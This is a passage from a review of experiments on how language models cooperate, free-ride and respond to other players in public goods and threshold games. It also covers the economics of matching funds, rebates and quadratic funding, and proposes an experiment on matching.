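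The models' explanations suggest that ordinary models sometimes get the payoffs wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that in groups where cooperation increased, 84.5% of the explanations for contributions mentioned maximising the player's payoff. Llama-3.3-70B explained one contribution of 20 tokens by arguing that it would maximise the project's earnings and "by extension, my own payoff". With seven members in the group, a player loses 77% of each token it contributes unless rewards from the others make up the difference. Some of Llama's generosity may therefore be a mistake that more careful calculation would prevent. Free-riding appeared in 0.1% of explanations in the groups where cooperation increased, compared with 28% in groups where contributions declined. However, GPT-4o classified the explanations, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice.

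If reasoning models free-ride partly because they calculate better, they should cooperate more when cooperating earns them more. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tests this with the harmony game, in which each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they tried to match a hostile partner. The newer reasoning models Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. The newer models still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced their reasoning budgets, so part of the improvement probably comes from training.

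But correct arithmetic cannot explain every case. When a game is likely to continue, a selfish player can do best by cooperating as long as the others do. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models with downloadable weights play up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and told them to aim for long-term rewards. Even so, removing the written reasoning often made cooperation more stable.

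The largest effect was in Llama-3.3-70B. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, with the last 80 rounds in its prompt, it cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned in writing first. In the three-player public goods game, with the same amount of history, it cooperated 100% of the time even when it reasoned first.

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons at all. Liu and colleagues found that written reasoning often listed past defections, which may make retaliation easier to justify. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples of reasoning about the long-term future of the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. About 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to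 cooperate. However, its cooperation also rose in three games that were not in the training data and used different labels for the options, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised an answer.

### Newer models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that free-riding has spread to more models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a later version of Qwen3-30B in four one-shot games, including a three-player public goods game in which each player got back 0.5 of every unit they contributed. All four models nearly always chose the selfish option. Gemini 3 Flash did so with its reasoning on or off, so turning reasoning off no longer preserved cooperation in this case.

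However, every model was prompted to maximise its own points. Contributing nothing is the best way to do that in the public goods game, and if a model already contributes nothing without reasoning, reasoning cannot lower its contributions further. GPT-4o, which had contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's trials, free-rode about 80% of the time under these instructions. The results therefore show that newer models can follow a selfish instruction, but not how much they would contribute without one.

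Tewolde and colleagues speculate that ordinary models now defect because developers train them on text produced by earlier reasoning models. If so, switching off reasoning would not restore contributions. But the instruction to maximise points is a simpler explanation for the defection.

Affonso tested models without giving them a selfish goal, and the drop in cooperation with reasoning largely disappeared. Switching reasoning on barely changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated. The largest difference was in the DeepSeek pair, where R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado found. In both pairs, and in Claude Haiku 4.5, the reasoning version scored higher on strategic depth, so the models reasoned further ahead without becoming consistently less cooperative. These cooperation rates pool ten games, most of them repeated, so a drop limited to one-shot public goods games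 could go unnoticed.

The companies' newer models have not become generally less cooperative either. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma of *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude 3.5 cooperated 56.8% of the time and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 56.7%, while GPT-4o cooperated 42.9% of the time and GPT-5.2 54.4%. The newer models also distinguished more sharply between generous and exploitative partners. The researchers warn that the generations differ in training data, size and safety training as well as reasoning, so this comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

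Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found that the effect depends on the model. Reasoning pushed only some of their four models towards defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

None of these experiments repeats the original test on a frontier model from 2026, using a one-shot public goods game with no stated goal and switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The older finding is therefore unconfirmed for current models. Reasoning models also do not all behave alike. In the last round of the 20-round game, when players have nothing left to gain from a partner's goodwill, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which also reasoned before choosing, always cooperated with them.

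## How models respond to other players over repeated rounds

People in public goods games usually match part of what others give, and their contributions fall from round to round. Many language models also respond to the other players, but only some models give less over time. Others hold steady, and a few give more.

### Matching what others give

The most detailed test comes from a June 2026 working draft by Teo, an independent researcher. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo ran each size with and without instruction training, at five temperatures and two levels of numerical precision, and with three prompt wordings, for 360 settings in total. In each setting, 24 groups of four played ten rounds, the same number of players as in St. Gallen, where 96 people played the same game for Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter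 (2008).

In a separate test, Teo used the strategy method to measure how strongly three of the models respond to other players. The result is a slope, the number of extra tokens a model gives when the others' average contribution rises by one token. A slope of 0 means the model gives the same amount whatever the others give, and a slope of 1 means it matches every change in full.

| Player | Slope across temperatures | Standard error |
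|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.12–0.23 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.25–0.34 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.47–0.70 | 0.07–0.15 |
| Human conditional cooperators | 0.5–0.7 | – |

The 32B model responds to other players about as strongly as human conditional cooperators do, but the 1.5B model responds only weakly. The estimates for the 7B model are too imprecise to place it firmly between them.

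Affonso measured something similar in newer and larger models by counting how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected in the previous round.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

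Most of the 25 models cooperated far more often after their partner cooperated than after it defected. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner had done, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly more with partners who had just defected. These figures pool ten games, so some of the gaps may arise because both sides cooperate more in some games than in others. Pooling could also explain Llama's odd pattern. Teo's slopes avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the other players' contributions.

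### Whether contributions decline

In St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about eight of the 20 tokens over the whole game. In Teo's models, average contributions rose slightly at every size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round. Contributions fell in a few individual settings, mostly the 3B model with a competitive prompt, but by at most 0.63 tokens per round. The averages include versions without instruction training, whose contributions rose more steeply relative to where they started.

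Teo concludes that the models are "static", meaning that they do not revise their expectations during the game. But a flat path can also come from a model that responds to the others in every round. Suppose a model gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 for each token the others give on average. If four copies play together and start at 10 tokens, they will stay at 10, because 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. If they start at 6, their contributions will rise. If the model instead gave 1 token plus 0.6 per token, contributions starting at 10 would fall to 7 and then to 5.2, much as they do among people. The path therefore depends on the starting point and the whole contribution schedule, not just its slope. Teo also wrote a prompt that asks models to predict the others' contributions, which could have tested the claim directly, but the draft reports no results from it.

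Other models do contribute less as the rounds go on. In the three-player game in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0 cooperated 40–60% of the time at first, but cooperation then collapsed, faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. In the game run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, o1-mini's contributions fell to zero.

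*When Agents Lie* (2026), a study of deception in repeated games, found that models behaved differently over time in the same public goods game. It reports earnings for groups made up of copies of one model, where average earnings rise and fall with contributions. Over ten rounds, a Claude model's average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, and a Llama model's fell from 5.99 to 5.21. A GPT model's rose at first but ended at 5.03, close to where they started. Whether contributions decline as they do in human groups therefore depends on the model, and researchers cannot assume either outcome.

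In a second version of Teo's game, a player could punish another by paying one token to take three from them. This option raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by between 0.25 and 2.3. Three of the mid-sized models punished generous players more than stingy ones, and only the 32B model clearly punished stingy players more. Players who had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so retaliation does not explain the pattern. Teo treats the choice of targets as a preliminary finding because it changed with model size and prompt wording.

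### The last round

In the last round, contributing can't encourage others to contribute later, so a player that cares only about its own earnings should contribute nothing. If everyone foresees this, contributing in the second-to-last round can't encourage later contributions either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Economists call this reasoning backward induction.

Teo found that the 32B model with instruction training gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had a fixed length of ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount at every temperature except one. Teo's sample prompt for this test describes a ten-round game, lists only two past rounds, and then announces that the current round is the last. If the actual test used the same history, this contradiction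 may have weakened the effect of the announcement.

Larger models often defect in the final round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60.9% to 32.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed, from 55.6% to 56.9%.

Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction to these choices. Opus seems to have treated the last round like any other, since its usual way of responding to partners is enough to produce its cooperation rate in that round. If about 59% of its partners cooperated in round 9, the response rates in the table above imply that Opus would cooperate 57% of the time in round 10.

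Some last-round defection also looks mechanical. In the game used in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, players contribute towards a shared target. One model withheld its last contribution in 93% of cases, whether or not the group still needed it.

### Telling a model that its partner is itself

In most self-play experiments, the prompt does not mention that the other players are copies of the same model. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether telling models that they are playing themselves changes their contributions. In their first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3-235B. Each game had 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round and got back 0.8 points for every point they contributed. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. It also included an instruction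 to put collective welfare first, an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, or neither. The researchers ran 100 games for every combination.

The effect of the false claim depended on the goal:

| Goal given to both players | Change in average contribution when the partner is "itself" |
|---|---|
| Maximise own payoff | 2.0 to 3.3 points higher |
| None | 0.1 to 0.5 points higher |
| Put collective welfare first | 0.4 to 2.8 points lower |

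A selfish player has a reason to contribute if it believes its partner is an exact copy. The copy will probably make the same choice, so either both will give or both will keep. Each earns 16 points per round if both give everything and 10 if both give nothing. This reasoning could explain the increase under the selfish prompt but not the drop under the collective one. Long and Teplica suggest that models with the collective goal may have been guarding against defection, but the models seldom discussed playing against themselves in their written reasoning.

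The first experiment also repeated the partner's identity in every round, which may have exaggerated the effect. In one game, Sonnet 4's output mentioned "the SEVENTH reminder" and interpreted the repetition as emphasising competition. The second experiment dropped the reminders, reworded the prompts and no longer asked for reasoning. The average differences shrank to at most 1.3 points, but it is unclear which of the three changes mattered.

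In a third experiment, four copies of one model played together, so the claim that its partners were copies was true. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the contributor. Under the collective prompt, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told its partners were copies, the opposite of its response in the first experiment. Llama 4 also contributed more under that prompt, while GPT-4o showed no significant change under any prompt. A partner's stated identity can therefore affect contributions, but these experiments give no reliable way to predict the direction.

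### Committed contributors

If models respond to what others give, a few generous players might raise the contributions of a whole group. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* tested this in groups of ten. Zero, one or two players in each group were scripted to always give everything, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Players chose what share of their wealth to give and carried their earnings into the next round. In half of the 108 sessions, they saw what each player had given, and in the other half they saw only the group average.

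Without committed contributors or public choices, contributions typically started near 55% of wealth and fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. Both changes improved this trend:

| Change to the group | Effect on the trend, per round | Resulting trend, per round |
|---|---|---|
| One committed contributor | +2.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Two committed contributors | +4.3 points | +1.2 points |
| Public choices | +3.1 points | 0.0 points |

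The figures exclude what the scripted players gave, so the improvement comes from the language models. Compared with DeepSeek-V3, the baseline, GPT-4.1 started 12 points higher, but its contributions declined faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash's trend was 4.4 points per round better than DeepSeek's, so its contributions rose even without committed contributors.

The researchers also asked each player to predict what the others would give. Players in groups with two committed contributors underestimated the others by 5 points more than players in groups with none did. They also gave 4 points less relative to their own predictions. The researchers interpret this as free-riding on the committed contributors, but ordinary conditional cooperation would produce the same gap. If a player with a slope of 0.6 expects the others to give 10 points more, it gives only 6 points more, so its contribution falls another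 4 points below its prediction.

The researchers added an eleventh round to test whether the effect lasted. Each model received 10 tokens for a single game with nine strangers, none of them committed contributors. Its only record of the earlier game was a summary of its own beliefs. Models that had played with committed contributors did not give significantly more than those that had not. Contributions varied much more by model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave considerably more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

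The one exception was GPT-4.1, which gave more to the strangers if it had previously played with two committed contributors and public choices. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that GPT-4.1 immediately returned to self-interest once nobody was watching. However, only six sessions combined GPT-4.1 with those two conditions, so the exception may be due to chance.

Contributions generally did not stay high once the models left the setting that had raised them. The researchers conclude that the models conformed to their surroundings without adopting cooperation as a norm. The eleventh round is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the program had deleted almost everything the models could have learned from. Even with a full memory, a conditional cooperator would have no reason to expect the same generosity from nine strangers.

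### Seeing who gave what

Public choices helped in that experiment but had the opposite effect in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. Ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B played 20 rounds of a standard public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens per round and got back 0.5 tokens for each one it contributed. By default, players saw only their own history and the group's total for the previous round. After the first round, the researchers added between zero and 90 one-way links, each letting one player see another's past contributions, so 90 links let every player see those of all the others.

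The group did best with few or no links. Its total earnings, with later rounds counting slightly less, averaged 9,299 with no links and 5,514 with all 90. A group that never contributed would earn about 2,570, and one that always contributed everything would earn about 12,830. The averages correspond to contributions of roughly 66% of the endowment with no links and 29% with all 90.

The arrangement of links also affected earnings. With 40 links, the group earned most when the links centred on a few well-connected players (8,870) and least when they formed two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge (6,189). The researchers suggest that low contributions become entrenched within each cluster. Evolutionary models often predict the opposite, because clusters can protect cooperators from free-riders. In those models, successful strategies spread, whereas the players here reacted to what they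 saw without comparing earnings.

The players imitated one another. For each extra token that the visible players gave on average, a player contributed 0.38 tokens more in the next round, controlling for the player's own last contribution and those of the players it could not see. This is close to the slope of 0.25–0.34 that Teo found for the same model with the strategy method.

The researchers argue that imitation spread low contributions through the group, but imitation alone cannot explain the fall in contributions. If every player sees all the others' contributions and moves part of the way towards their average, the group's average stays the same. Players may have given more weight to the lowest contributions, for example, or a list of other players' choices may have prompted this small model to focus more on its own earnings.

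Full visibility does not always have this effect, even on the same model. Teo's players also saw every individual contribution, yet Qwen 2.5 7B with instruction training and a neutral prompt still gave 15.6 of its 20 tokens in the last round. Teo's groups had four players instead of ten and used different prompts, and either difference could explain the gap. The amount of history may also matter. Liu and colleagues showed players between zero and 80 past rounds and report that longer histories reduced cooperation. Whether showing agents one another's contributions will help therefore needs to be tested with the specific model, group size and prompt.

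## How contributions respond to returns and matching funds

Players can decide how much to contribute based on what others give and what each contributed token earns. Matching funds, which add outside money to individual contributions, can change those earnings. Several experiments with language models have varied the return on contributions, and the effect on how much the models give ranges from none to a clear increase. How models would respond to an actual match can still only be inferred.

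### The price of giving

Under a linear match, a sponsor adds $m$ tokens to the pool for each token a player contributes. Raising the pool by one token then costs the player $1/(1+m)$ tokens, which economists call the price of giving. With a one-to-one match, the price is half a token.

In the four-player game with an own return of 0.4, the match raises the own return to $0.4(1+m)$:

| Match per token | Price of giving | Own return | Change in a player's earnings from giving all 20 tokens |
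|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 | −12 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 | −8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −4 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.2 | +4 |

Once the match exceeds 1.5-to-one, a player earns the most by giving everything, whatever the others do. A purely selfish player would therefore give nothing under a one-to-one match and everything under a two-to-one match, so a large contribution above the threshold is no longer a sign of generosity.

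The match needed to make contributing worthwhile rises with the size of the group. A player gains by contributing when $m$, the number of tokens the sponsor adds for each token contributed, is greater than $N/\alpha - 1$, where $N$ is the number of players and $\alpha$ the multiplier. With 100 players and the same multiplier of 1.6, the sponsor would have to add more than 61.5 tokens for each one contributed, which makes a linear match an expensive way to end free-riding in a large community.

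A sponsor can also lower the price of giving with a rebate, which returns part of each gift to the giver. A 50% rebate has the same price as a one-to-one match. In the four-player game, a 60% rebate has the same price as a 1.5-to-one match, and either one leaves a selfish player indifferent between giving and keeping.

### Quadratic funding

In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed a match that grows with the number of donors. Under their rule, now usually called quadratic funding, a project that receives the gifts $c_1, c_2, \dots$ gets a total of

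$$F = \Big(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\Big)^2 .$$

Ten gifts of $1 yield $100, because the square roots of the gifts add up to 10 and 10 squared is 100. The sponsor pays the other $90. A single gift of $10 yields only $10, so the sponsor adds nothing.

To see what the rule does to incentives, let $V_i(F)$ be the value in money that donor $i$ gets from the project when its funding is $F$. The donor chooses a gift $c_i$ to maximise $V_i(F) - c_i$. A small increase in the gift raises its square root by $1/(2\sqrt{c_i})$ times that increase, and squaring the sum multiplies the effect by $2\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}$. The project therefore gains $\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}/\sqrt{c_i}$ for each extra unit of money, and the donor stops when

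$$V_i'(F)\cdot\frac{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}} = 1 .$$

If ten donors have each given $1, the fraction equals 10, so an extra cent from any of them brings the project about ten cents. A lone donor's fraction is 1, so the gift attracts no match. The fraction is largest for small gifts to popular projects. For example, an eleventh donor who gives one cent raises the project's funding from $100 to $102.01. Anyone who values a project that others already support therefore has a reason to give something.

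The condition also shows why the rule is efficient in theory. It makes each donor's marginal value equal to $\sqrt{c_i}/\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}$, and these fractions add up to 1, so funding stops when one more dollar is worth one dollar to all the donors together. With $n$ identical donors and no match, funding stops much earlier, when one more dollar is still worth $n$ dollars to the group. The proof assumes that each donor's value rises with funding at a diminishing rate, and that donors ignore where the sponsor's money comes from.

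Unlike a linear match, quadratic funding also makes a selfish player's best response depend on what the other players give. Suppose the experimenter applies the formula in the four-player game, multiplies the result by 1.6 and splits it equally. If the other three each give $x$ tokens, the condition becomes $0.4(\sqrt{c}+3\sqrt{x})/\sqrt{c}=1$, which gives $c = 4x$. A selfish player should give all 20 tokens if the others give 5 each, but nothing if they give nothing. Everyone giving everything and everyone giving nothing are both equilibria, so the outcome could depend on what a model expects the others to give.

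### When the matching pool is limited

Quadratic funding can require more money than any sponsor has. Pasquini (2020) points out in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that the required match grows roughly with the square of the number of donors. A thousand gifts of $1 would require a match of $999,000.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, fixes its matching pool in advance. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) puts the usual pool at $50,000 to $200,000 per round. When a round ends, Gitcoin calculates each project's match with its matching formula, then rescales all the matches so they add up to the pool. Projects also receive their direct donations.

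Pasquini found that in two Gitcoin rounds in late 2020, which lasted 19 and 16 days, the main categories used up their matching money in less than four days. After that, one project could gain a larger match only if others received less. Suppose full matches under the formula would total five times the pool. If one donor to a project with ten $1 gifts adds a cent, the project gains about 2.8 cents instead of ten. This is the cent itself plus a fifth of the nine cents that a full match would have added. The 1.8 cents of matching money comes out of other projects' matches.

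Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, works out the donor's condition for a variant that pays out only the matching pool and keeps the donations for later rounds. Write $D$ for the pool, $F_p$ for the amount that the formula assigns to project $p$, and $T$ for the sum of these amounts over all projects. The donor gives to project $p$ until

$$\frac{\sum_j\sqrt{c_j}}{\sqrt{c_i}}\cdot\frac{D}{T}\cdot\Big[V_p' - \sum_q \frac{F_q}{T}\,V_q'\Big] = 1 .$$

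The first fraction is the same as before, and $D/T$ is the factor by which the limited pool shrinks every payment. The bracket compares the donor's value from one more dollar for this project with the average for all projects, weighted by their funding. It is zero for a donor who considers all projects equally worthwhile. Such a donor has no reason to give in this variant, because a gift moves money between projects without adding any to the current round. Each gift also increases $T$, so moving the same amount takes a larger gift as the round goes on.

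The evidence on how Gitcoin's donors respond to the pool is limited. Pasquini found that they contributed less when the pool covered a smaller share of the matching the formula called for, as the theory predicts. But when the pool unexpectedly grew by 25% during one round, donors did not give more. By then the formula called for so much money that the larger pool barely improved the match, so donors may have had little reason to respond. Pasquini also found signs of strategic giving. At least two of every ten contributions that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated.

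### What models do when the return changes

The closest evidence on how language models respond to matching funds comes from games in which researchers vary the multiplier. Doubling the multiplier changes players' payoffs exactly as a one-to-one match does.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, had ten copies of a model play 20 rounds with multipliers from 0 to 4. At a multiplier of 0, every token contributed is lost, so neither a selfish player nor a generous one has a reason to contribute. GPT-3.5 still gave about as much as it did at other multipliers (roughly 60% of its tokens at the standard multiplier of 2). This is a clear case of a default contribution, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to a failure to understand the rules.

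That result is sometimes taken as a finding about language models in general, but two other models in the same experiment behaved differently. The table shows the share of tokens they contributed:

| Multiplier | Own return | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6.6% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 17.1% | 0% |

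The prompt told the models to maximise their own tokens, and giving nothing does that at every multiplier in the table. Gemini's contributions therefore changed as little with the multiplier as GPT-3.5's, but Gemini's were correct under that instruction. Because contributors never got back more than one token for each token they gave, the experiment cannot show whether Gemini would contribute if giving were profitable.

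Llama's contributions rose at the highest multiplier, when giving cost it less and helped the group more. The increase may be partly noise, because the 6.6% comes from one of five runs at a multiplier of 2, and contributions in those runs ranged from 6.4% to 15.3%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 at a multiplier of 2 raised Llama's contributions to 66%, a much larger effect than any change in the return had.

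*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* found a more consistent response in its three-player game, where each player either gave 10 tokens or kept them. With multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, a player got back 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97 tokens for each token they gave. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and ChatGPT 4.0 all cooperated more at higher multipliers in most rounds, in both English and Vietnamese. The paper shows cooperation rates only as curves, each averaged over six to ten runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

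Selfishness cannot explain this pattern, because a player earns more in any round by keeping the tokens at all three multipliers. The prompts told each player to be either cooperative or selfish, and those told to be selfish cooperated no more than about 2% of the time. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from players told to cooperate. Higher returns seem to increase contributions from models told to cooperate, while models told to be selfish hold back until contributing earns them more than keeping the tokens, if they respond at all.

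*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) tested whether a change in procedure has the same effect at different returns. Small Llama, Mistral and Qwen models played in groups of four. Asking the models about their expectations raised contributions by 0.98 tokens at an own return of 0.4, 1.06 at 0.5 and 1.22 at 0.8, and the differences between these effects were well within chance. Zelmer found that a similar question lowered people's contributions. *Behavior is Not Enough* compares experimental conditions at each return but does not report how much the models gave overall, so it does not show whether a higher return raised their giving.

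Affonso's published dataset may already contain a broader answer, since it includes public goods games at three own returns. Splitting the contributions by return would show how newer models respond, at least below the point where giving becomes profitable.

### Changing only the size of the payoffs

A match changes the return on giving, but it can also change the numbers in the prompt, which can affect a model's choices even when the incentives stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma where players had to keep their total penalty low. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

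For a player that cares only about its penalties, this is like switching from dollars to cents and should make no difference. Yet each model's cooperation rate varied more than chance would explain:

| Model | Lowest rate across scales | Highest rate across scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
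| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok and GPT cooperated more at larger stakes, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. The largest changes occurred at the low end of the scale. Each model played 2,000 games against copies of itself, so the estimates are unusually precise.

Some of these changes may come from models misreading the game. The prompts told each player to be either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, but a model would show this reversal if it treated the penalties as rewards of the same size. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the option that the researchers count as cooperation would be the selfish one.

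Some evidence supports this explanation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been maximising its penalties when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the stakes were very low. In the newer experiment, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal as maximising a reward. These faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, though, because four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

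An experiment on matching funds should keep the units fixed. If the prompt with matching shows larger numbers than the prompt without it, a change in giving may be a response to those numbers rather than to the match.

### How people respond to matches and rebates

Experiments on charitable giving provide a human benchmark. Unlike a player in a public goods game, a donor to charity gets no share of the money back, so a match makes giving cheaper but never profitable. People respond only moderately to the lower price. The average price elasticity in earlier studies is about −0.46, meaning that a 1% fall in the price raises giving by about 0.46%.

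People have also responded differently to matches and rebates that set the same price of giving. In 2003, Eckel and Grossman found that charities received more under a match, and several later experiments had the same result. Part of the gap came from participants who misunderstood the offers, and part came from the range of choices. A donor with 1,000 yen can send the charity up to 2,000 yen with a one-to-one match, but only 1,000 yen with a 50% rebate. When Higgs and Uler gave both groups the same range in a 2026 study, the difference in how strongly people responded to the price disappeared, and only a modest advantage for matching remained.

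In these experiments, the researchers assigned donors to a match or a rebate, but outside the laboratory donors often have to claim a rebate or seek out a matching campaign. Sasaki, Ishihara and Kato (2026), in *Rebate versus Matching, Again*, tested whether that step matters. They randomly assigned 2,400 Japanese adults to five groups: one with no subsidy, two with an automatic match or rebate, and two that had to opt in to a match or rebate. Everyone decided how much of 1,000 yen (about $7.50) to donate, and one in ten, chosen at random, received the money and had their decision carried out.

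When the subsidy was automatic, the total the charity received did not differ measurably between the match and the rebate. When people had to opt in, the match's advantage was nearly four times as large, mainly because the rebate lost much of its effect. The people who chose the match tended to be those whose donations it increased the most. With the rebate, those who would have increased their donations the most seemed, if anything, less likely to opt in. Sasaki and colleagues cannot fully explain this. How well a subsidy works therefore depends on more than the price of giving.

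### An experiment that would fill the gap

No published experiment appears to offer language models a donation match or place them in a quadratic funding round. A basic version could use the four-player game with matches of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.4, 1.6 and 2 tokens per token contributed. The instructions would state no goal in some games, and in others would tell the model to maximise its own earnings or the group's. A model that correctly maximises its own earnings would contribute nothing at matches of 1.4 or less and everything at 1.6 or more, while one that maximises the group's earnings would contribute everything at every match.

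A model with a default contribution would also give the same amount in every condition, so the experiment should include a version in which the pool returns nothing. An agent that still contributes in that version is not responding to the payoffs.

Three further comparisons would separate the effect of the price from the effect of the wording:

- **A higher multiplier with no sponsor.** A multiplier of 3.2 gives players the same payoffs as a one-to-one match with a multiplier of 1.6. Any difference in giving must come from the description.
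- **A fixed gift from the sponsor.** If the sponsor adds the same sum whatever the players do, the own return stays at 0.4. An increase in giving would then be a response to the sponsor's presence.
- **A rebate of equal price.** Researchers could offer it automatically in some games and require the model to claim it in others, as in the Japanese experiment.

The strategy method would work well for quadratic funding because the selfish best response is four times what each of the others gives, up to the full 20 tokens. If the others each give 0, 1, 2 or 5 tokens, a selfish player should give 0, 4, 8 or 20. A model that copies the others would give 0, 1, 2 or 5, so its answers would be easy to tell apart from correct ones.

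The last step would be to add several projects that share a limited matching pool, as on Gitcoin. Researchers could then test whether models give less, or choose different projects, when their gifts mostly take matching money away from other projects.

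## Contribution thresholds, collective risk and refundable pledges

Some public goods exist only if total contributions reach a set amount. Suppose four neighbours want a playground that costs $100 and is worth $40 to each of them. If the other three have paid $75 between them, the fourth does best to pay the missing $25. If the others have paid nothing, the fourth would have to spend $100 on something worth $40, so it is better to keep the money. The best response depends on how close the others have come to the required total, unlike in the standard public goods game.

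The playground game therefore has many equilibria. In one, nobody pays, and in the others the payments add up to exactly $100 and nobody pays more than $40. The neighbours could each pay $25, or they could pay $40, $40, $20 and nothing, where one neighbour free-rides and the other three still can't gain by paying less. A threshold turns part of the free-riding problem into a coordination problem, because the neighbours have to settle on the same outcome even though each would like the others to pay more.

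### A target with a risk of disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests language models in a threshold game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to study how groups deal with climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and everyone then sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, all six keep their remaining units. If it falls short, they all lose them with probability $p$. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

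If the group reaches the target in equal shares, each player gives 20 units and keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 units with probability $1-p$. For players who care only about average earnings, reaching the target is better when

$$20 > 40(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Below a 50% risk, the group does best to ignore the target. Above it, the group does best to collect exactly 120 units.

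One player can add at most 40 units, which can't reach the 120-unit threshold if nobody else gives, so nobody giving is an equilibrium at every risk below 100%. If the pool ends at exactly 120, a player who gave $x$ keeps $40-x$. The player's best alternative is to give nothing and keep 40 with probability $1-p$, which is no better on average if $x \le 40p$. Six such contributions can add up to 120 only if $p$ is at least ½. At a 90% risk, six contributions of 20 form an equilibrium, and so do three contributions of 30 and three of 10.

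Contributing costs the giver and helps nobody when the risk is zero, or when the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. Neither caution nor generosity can explain a contribution in these situations, so they are a good test of whether an agent contributes by default.

### Giving that ignores the risk

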